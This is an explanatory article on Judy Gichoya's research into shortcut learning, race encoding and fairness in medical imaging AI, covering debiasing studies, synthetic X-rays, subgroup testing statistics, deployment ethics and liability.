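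Her pathology example comes from a December 2024 preprint by Clusmann and colleagues on models that take both images and text. According to the National Academies summary, the models were almost perfect when the text labels were correct, no better than chance without labels, and completely wrong when the labels were misleading. This differs a little from the cows and camels example, because a label gives the answer outright. Much stronger models have come out since, so the result may not hold for current ones.

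### Can explanation tools find the shortcut?

At the symposium, Sylvain Costes, a former NASA data officer, suggested that explainable AI could catch these problems. The usual tool is a saliency map, which colors the parts of an image that most affected the model's score. Gichoya was doubtful, and cited work by Jayashree Kalpathy-Cramer showing that the explanations can change if you present the same chest X-rays in a different order. In a 2023 review, she, Banerjee and colleagues also warned that saliency maps have limited repeatability, and that people without medical training may not recognize a shortcut even when the map shows it.

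DeGrave and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, calling explainable AI a prerequisite for using these models on patients. But they tested what their maps showed. When the maps highlighted the left-right markers, the team swapped the markers to see whether the predictions changed. An unreliable map can still be valuable when used this way, because a wrong suggestion only wastes an experiment.

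Some shortcuts won't show up on a saliency map. *Mask of Truth* (2025), a study that covered up parts of medical images, warns that a model for detecting glaucoma in eye photographs could be using the wrong feature of the correct region. Saliency maps are probably even less useful for race recognition, since the signal is spread over most of the chest X-ray.

### Does a model that can recognize race use it?

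Gichoya said that if the data contain details of how hospitals care for patients, "the model is going to still figure it out and use it." The pneumonia and hip fracture studies support her claim that models both identify and use such information when it concerns hospitals and scanners. There is also plenty of evidence that models identify patients' race, but much less that they use it.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues write in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) that a model may encode race, but that it is unclear how to tell whether the model uses this information.

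For example, suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, *a* for cloudiness in the lungs and *b* for overall brightness, and calculates its pneumonia score as 3*a* + 0*b*. If brightness differs between racial groups, a researcher can train a new last layer that predicts race from *b*. But *b* doesn't affect the pneumonia score, so two patients with equally cloudy lungs get the same score whatever their race. If the formula were 3*a* + 1*b*, the patient with the brighter image would get a higher score. The new layer would predict race with the same AUC in both networks.

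Gichoya co-wrote *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an important attempt to get past this problem. The researchers trained models to detect disease in chest X-rays, eye photographs and skin images, then retrained only the last part of each model to predict age, sex and race. All the kinds of model encoded a significant amount of demographic information.

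They then compared models. Those that predicted demographics best also had the biggest fairness gaps, meaning differences in diagnostic accuracy between groups, according to an MIT release published as Lab Manager's *AI Medical Image Analyses Can Be Biased*. Using demographics as a shortcut would produce this correlation, but other causes could too. For instance, if hospital records are less accurate for Black patients, a model can be less accurate for them without using race.

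The debiasing experiments are more informative. When the team trained models on X-rays from one Boston hospital in a way that stripped out demographic information, the fairness gaps shrank on new patients from that hospital. This is close to the experiment that the Reading Race study lacked, and it suggests that the models had been using the information. But the gaps also shrank when the team penalized models for doing worse on one group, without trying to remove demographic information, so smaller gaps alone don't prove that race was the cause.

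The improvement also didn't hold up well on images from five other hospital datasets. Overall accuracy stayed high, but some of the debiased models again had large fairness gaps. The models stripped of demographic information did only slightly better than the others. Either the stripping didn't work on unfamiliar images, or something other than encoded demographics was producing much of the gap. The most reasonable reading is that some diagnostic models do use demographic information, which accounts for an unknown share of their unequal errors.

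Foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, can have the same problem. Gichoya cites *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), which tested one trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. The model's score was the share of sick patients it caught minus the share of healthy patients it wrongly flagged. Compared with its average across groups, this score was 10.7 to 11.6 percent lower for finding fluid around the lungs in Black patients, and 6.8 to 7.8 percent lower for recognizing normal X-rays in women. An ordinary network trained only on the Stanford images used for the test had smaller gaps. The researchers had balanced the test patients for age and disease rates, so those differences can't explain the result. But the study tested only one foundation model, and it doesn't show that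 race or sex caused the unequal performance.

A model that uses race wouldn't necessarily hurt patients, either. In their 2023 review, Banerjee and colleagues mention an algorithm for knee arthritis that reduces known biases in how doctors assess pain, though such models can also recognize race. They leave open whether recognizing race contributes to the benefit.

More recent work has done more to show that models encode demographic information than that they use it. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a foundation model with three experienced radiologists, who judged each patient's sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. The model encoded demographic information "beyond human levels". The Reading Race study did not include a comparison with radiologists.

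*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines many published methods for detecting shortcuts into one software package. Two of its authors, Po-Chih Kuo and Leo Anthony Celi, had worked on the race study. On the Stanford chest X-rays, six or seven of 13 methods flagged race, depending on the network. But three of the 13 also flagged a shortcut in every set of random data that contained none. Of the other ten, only three or four flagged race, and on the Boston X-rays only two did. The package also counts a model as having a shortcut if its inner layers hold demographic information beyond what the diagnosis explains. This means the model encodes that information, so even if every method flagged race, that wouldn't prove the model uses race to make its predictions.

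A direct test would change only the race signal in an X-ray and check whether the diagnosis changes. *RoentMod* (2026) ran a similar test for disease, using an image generator to add a single abnormality to normal chest X-rays. Existing models then also raised their predictions for other diseases. This may be a shortcut, but some lung diseases look alike, and the generator may have added more than the intended abnormality. Nobody can yet run a clean version of this test for race because it isn't known exactly which parts of the image to change.

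## What does she say should be done about bias?

Developers can't remove information about race from an X-ray, because nobody knows exactly which parts of the image contain it. So most of Gichoya's advice is about finding out which patients a model fails and deciding what to do with that model.

### Datasets that record who the patients are

Most imaging datasets are poorly suited to this work. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of US studies whose data came mostly from California, Massachusetts and New York, with none from 34 states. Another review covered 23 chest X-ray datasets. Two recorded race or ethnicity, and one recorded insurance status. Without a record of patients' race, researchers can't measure a model's error rate for Black patients.

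EMBED, the Emory breast imaging dataset, has millions of images from patients of many races and ages, according to Brown, and includes both routine screening and follow-up exams. By August 2024 the lab also had a million chest X-rays, a set of knee X-rays and a set of intensive care records. Gichoya told Endovascular Today that converting hospital images to ordinary picture files throws away much of the information stored with them. The lost information can include the scanner settings, which researchers need to check whether a model is recognizing how the hospital took the picture.

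On the Cook Medical podcast, Gichoya said the work behind EMBED now also supports Emory's cancer registry, since registries run about two years behind. She also said that screening catches only 14 percent of all cancers, which makes it "a bad test, in my opinion." But a figure for all cancers is a poor measure of mammography, because most kinds of cancer have no routine screening test. Etta Pisano gave better evidence of room for improvement. According to the National Academies, she said at the Beebe Symposium that about 40 percent of the breast cancers found by screening were visible in retrospect on an earlier mammogram.

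Gichoya no longer expects diverse data to cure bias. In the 2023 paper, she and her colleagues call it "incorrect" to assume that adding minority patients is enough. One reason is that some patients die before anyone can scan them. Bystanders who witness a cardiac arrest are less likely to give CPR if the person is Black or Hispanic, so fewer of these patients live long enough to appear in a heart imaging dataset. Adding more survivors doesn't replace the people who died, who may have differed from those who lived. Patients also belong to several groups at once, so a dataset with plenty of Black patients may still have very few who are old and uninsured.

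Her warning about "Frankenstein datasets" is narrower in this paper than in her talks. Here the term means collections assembled from other datasets and redistributed under a new name. A developer could train on the original and test on the renamed copy without realizing that both contain the same patients. The paper suggests starting instead with RadImageNet, a public collection of 1.35 million radiology images, and fine-tuning on a smaller dataset.

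Pooling data from different hospitals isn't always harmful, though. The danger comes from merging datasets without checking how they differ. The pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues trained maintained their performance in Indiana when the two training hospitals had equal disease rates.

### Synthetic X-rays

Gichoya told Endovascular Today that she was skeptical of synthetic data at first, but by September 2025 she was recommending it in RSNA's *Addressing Bias in Imaging AI to Improve Patient Equity*. Her team had trained a diffusion model on CheXpert, the Stanford chest X-ray collection, along with each patient's age, sex, race and diseases. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images until it can turn pure noise into a new image. The team then generated three sets of X-rays, varying how closely the images had to match the requested characteristics.

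The team trained disease detectors on real images, synthetic images or both. Those trained only on synthetic images had somewhat lower AUCs than those trained on real ones, so Gichoya's statement that synthetic training "can match the performance" of real data is a little generous. Adding synthetic images to the real ones improved the results on CheXpert and at outside hospitals, especially for rare conditions. RSNA calls the improvement statistically significant but gives no AUCs, so it's hard to tell whether the gain would matter to patients.

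A second part of the project compared ways of making detectors fairer, such as giving more weight to under-represented groups, and tested them on five outside datasets. Gichoya concluded that models encoding less demographic information tend to be fairer at new hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, including Gichoya, had reported a similar result in 2024, though the advantage in that study was slight.

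Gichoya is also interested in using synthetic images for testing. A hospital with few X-rays of Black patients with enlarged hearts could generate a thousand of them. But the generator learns from the same kind of records as the models it is supposed to test. Gichoya and colleagues encountered this problem in 2023 when they prompted an image generator called Roentgen for collapsed lungs without chest tubes. The images showed fragments of tubes and no obvious collapsed lung. A detector that relies on tubes fails on patients without them, and Roentgen couldn't generate the images needed to test for that failure. Generators have improved since, but a hospital would still need real patients to confirm the results.

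### Can 20 cases reveal a gap?

"We need to think about testing more than training," Gichoya said at the Beebe Symposium, because foundation models still take shortcuts despite being trained on far more data than older models. Her advice to clinicians in Brown's article starts with subgroup analysis, by care setting as well as race. For example, a model with a good overall score may do badly on emergency patients. The problem may go unnoticed because, as she told RSNA, AI makes a prediction every time and can't answer "I do not know."

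Regulatory approval doesn't guarantee thorough testing or reporting. Gichoya and colleagues cite a review of 151 imaging AI products that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by November 2021. Only 4 percent came with demographic information about the test patients, and only 34 percent had been tested at more than one institution.

At the symposium, Gichoya suggested that even a rural hospital could help identify where a model fails by contributing just 20 cases for testing. Whether 20 cases are enough depends on the kind of failure.

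Suppose the hospital tests a model on 20 X-rays that show a collapsed lung. If the model works poorly on images from the hospital's scanner and misses half of them, the problem will be obvious. If it misses one in ten on average, the chance of seeing at least one miss is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. But a perfect score wouldn't prove much, since a model that gets all 20 right could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence limit.

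Finding a racial gap is much harder. Suppose the model misses 10 percent of collapsed lungs in white patients and 20 percent in Black patients, and the hospital tests it on ten cases from each group. On average, it will miss one case among the white patients and two among the Black patients, but it will miss more among the Black patients in only 62 percent of such tests. A fair model that misses 10 percent in both groups would also miss more among the Black patients in 34 percent of tests. So 20 cases can't reliably distinguish a model that fails Black patients twice as often from one that fails both groups equally often.

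To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap at the usual level of statistical significance, the hospital would need about 200 X-rays showing a collapsed lung from each group. If 5 percent of its X-rays show one, it would have to go through 8,000 X-rays, even with equal numbers of Black and white patients.

Published studies are often too small as well. Gichoya and colleagues cite a review of 86 external validation studies, which used a median of 240 cases, a little under half of them positive. If those positive cases were split evenly between two racial groups, each group would have about 56, and a study of that size would detect the same gap only about three times in ten.

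Gichoya's suggestion works better if many hospitals take part. Twenty hospitals with 20 cases of collapsed lung each would supply the 400 needed. Researchers would have to compare Black and white patients within each hospital, or a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

In a February 2026 talk for AIM-AHEAD, a program funded by the National Institutes of Health, Gichoya discussed why medical AI that does well in research often fails in hospitals. According to AIM-AHEAD's *AI Optimization Subcore Office Hours and Discussion Forum* (2026), she blamed weak quality control more than weak algorithms, and called for checking labels, monitoring models in use and continuing surveillance once they are on the market.

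The 2023 paper gives an example of what happens without this. Hundreds of hospitals used a model from the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it at Michigan Medicine, it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so it was partly detecting infections that doctors already suspected. Nurses covered the video camera where remote staff watched the alerts and kept interrupting them.

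### Deploying a model that helps only some patients

Gichoya doesn't think hospitals should wait for a perfectly fair model. At the symposium she said bias means that "your AI does not work equally for everyone," which is different from an AI that doesn't work at all. In October 2025 she told Brown that a hospital can ethically deploy an imperfect one if it adds safeguards. Her example was an unnamed HIV prevention model that improved outcomes in men but not in women. "I would still deploy it because it saves lives," she said. She would also find out why women weren't benefiting and look for ways to help them.

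The case for this is strong. If women do no worse with the model than without it, withholding it would let men die whom it could have saved, without saving any women. Using the model also produces records that may show why it doesn't help women. At the same symposium, Amber Simpson of Queen's University argued that people should weigh the risks of biased data against the risks of keeping data locked up and avoiding AI.

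But a model that doesn't help women may still harm them. Suppose a clinic can give HIV prevention drugs to 100 people a month and used to treat 50 men and 50 women. If it adopts a model that is much better at identifying high-risk men than high-risk women, it may end up treating 80 men and 20 women, and infections among women could rise even as the total falls. A doctor might also decide from a low score that a woman doesn't need the drugs. A fix for women may also be slow, since companies have to go back to the regulator when they update an approved model.

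Gichoya's choice seems right if the clinic uses the model only for men at first, continues to use its existing method for women, reserves a fair share of the drugs for them, and tracks infections in both groups. Men would then benefit without leaving women worse off.

### Who is responsible when AI gets it wrong?

Leo Chiang, a moderator at the symposium, asked who is responsible when an AI model's mistake harms a patient. Gichoya said the burden tends to fall on the human in the loop, the clinician who makes the final decision, particularly because clinicians can get malpractice insurance. She also pointed to the FDA's warning that it can't do all the testing needed to ensure models are safe. She said hospitals that deploy the models "should be assuming responsibility and governance."

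The first part of her answer describes what usually happens, but it protects patients poorly. Radiologists can't see when a model is using race, as Gichoya has warned, and holding a doctor liable doesn't help the doctor spot a pattern that only appears across hundreds of patients. A model can also mislead clinicians. Gichoya and colleagues describe a study in which pathologists used one to tell two kinds of liver cancer apart. Its correct predictions didn't improve their accuracy, but its wrong ones reduced it.

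Hospitals have the records to find such patterns, so it makes more sense to hold them responsible. But a small hospital can't find most racial gaps alone, and the companies that sell the models often keep their training and test data private. Any workable arrangement has to make those companies partly responsible too.

When Simpson raised this, Pisano said that some companies are willing to accept liability for patients their software labels as negative. Gichoya worried that radiologists, who get good at their job by looking at negative scans, would have fewer scans to learn from if software took all the negative ones.

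### Using hidden signals to find disease

Gichoya said in 2022 that race recognition might be put to good use, and by 2024 she was giving much more attention in her talks to the benefits of hidden signals. In the abstract for a talk at AMLD Africa, a machine-learning conference, she wrote that models using only images could be useful for studying population health and for opportunistic screening, which means checking a scan taken for one reason for signs of other diseases or risks. Her evidence included models that predict breast cancer risk from mammograms better than standard risk scores do.

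Theo Dapamede, an Emory researcher who works with her, is pursuing a similar idea. Georgia Tech's *Georgia CTSA* (2026) advertises his talk on using AI to identify heart disease risk from mammograms. Many women already get mammograms, so this could find people at risk without another scan.

In her abstract, Gichoya names shortcut learning and poor explanation tools as the main obstacles. Choosing the wrong thing to predict is just as dangerous. The 2023 paper describes a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their health costs. The algorithm didn't use race, but it referred fewer Black patients because they received less care than equally sick white patients and so had lower costs. Gichoya's slide about "Judy" includes a forecast of Judy's health costs from a chest X-ray. A hospital that used such forecasts to decide who needs help would repeat the mistake,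 even if the forecasts were accurate.

In a 2021 study of knee pain, Emma Pierson and colleagues used patients' own pain scores to assess the severity of arthritis on X-rays, which reduced racial disparities in pain. Gichoya told Endovascular Today that this approach is also very good at identifying race. She asked whether the AI was finding arthritis that the usual grades miss or "being misled by racial indicators."

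Suppose Black patients report an average pain of 30 out of 100 and white patients report 20, even when radiologists give their knees the same grade. A model could reproduce this gap by detecting damage that the radiologists overlooked. It could also do so by detecting race and predicting 30 for every Black patient and 20 for every white patient, which would reveal nothing new about the knee. You can separate these explanations by looking only at Black patients. A model that detects real damage would tend to give higher scores to those in more pain, while the race-based model would give them all the same score.

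### Language models and foundation models

Gichoya has also studied bias in models that write text. She and her colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to write examples of patients with sarcoidosis, a chronic immune disease that is more common in Black people and women. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, 966 of 1,000 patients were Black, 835 were female and 810 were Black women. Doctors who learn from such examples may overdiagnose the disease in Black women and overlook it in other patients.

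Gichoya said the model was "just going to reflect what society reflects," but it greatly exaggerated the real racial difference in sarcoidosis. Black people are about 14 percent of the US population. To make up 96.6 percent of American sarcoidosis patients, they would have to get the disease at about 175 times the rate of everyone else, and the real difference is far smaller. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with much stronger models, so the 96.6 percent figure shouldn't be used to describe current ones. Repeating the test on a new model would be easy, since it only requires asking for a patient a thousand times and counting the results.

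On the Cook Medical podcast, around December 2025, she compared a foundation model to a prefabricated foundation that could support a church, a school or a hospital. AI agents go further, because the user may specify only the goal. She said companies would like to sell one model for everything, but that in practice "there's no one size that fits all."

She also pointed out that because these models need so much data and computing power, only a few places can build them and everyone else is a "downstream" user. This strengthens her case for testing, since a hospital that can't choose the training data can still check the results. Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2025), who reviewed fairness in medical imaging foundation models, are more hopeful about training. They think these models could improve fairness, but say reducing bias takes work at every stage of development.

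Gichoya has said less about the political change around equity. Recalling the attention to health disparities in 2020, she told Cook Medical that in 2025 "we are renaming those things to be something different." She didn't say who was renaming them or whether she agreed. The biography for her February 2026 talk doesn't mention equity, but an omission from one short biography is weak evidence that she has changed her mind. The biography for her May talk on expertise in the age of AI, part of Georgia Tech's *Georgia CTSA Lunch & Learn Series with Informatics Experts* (2026), still describes her work as "centered around using data science to study health equity."

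Her newer roles give her some influence over how others use AI. Intelerad's *RSNA 2026 Lunch and Learn* (2026), an announcement for a November panel, lists her as Emory's first James W. Wagner Chair in Ethics, a post that focuses on AI. Gardner's *New Academic AI Task Force pursues collective vision for Emory’s future* (2026) reports that she also leads the task force's research group. Her group will advise researchers in every field on when to disclose their use of AI, how risky different uses are and how to make the results reproducible. The task force plans to start publishing its guidance in early 2027.
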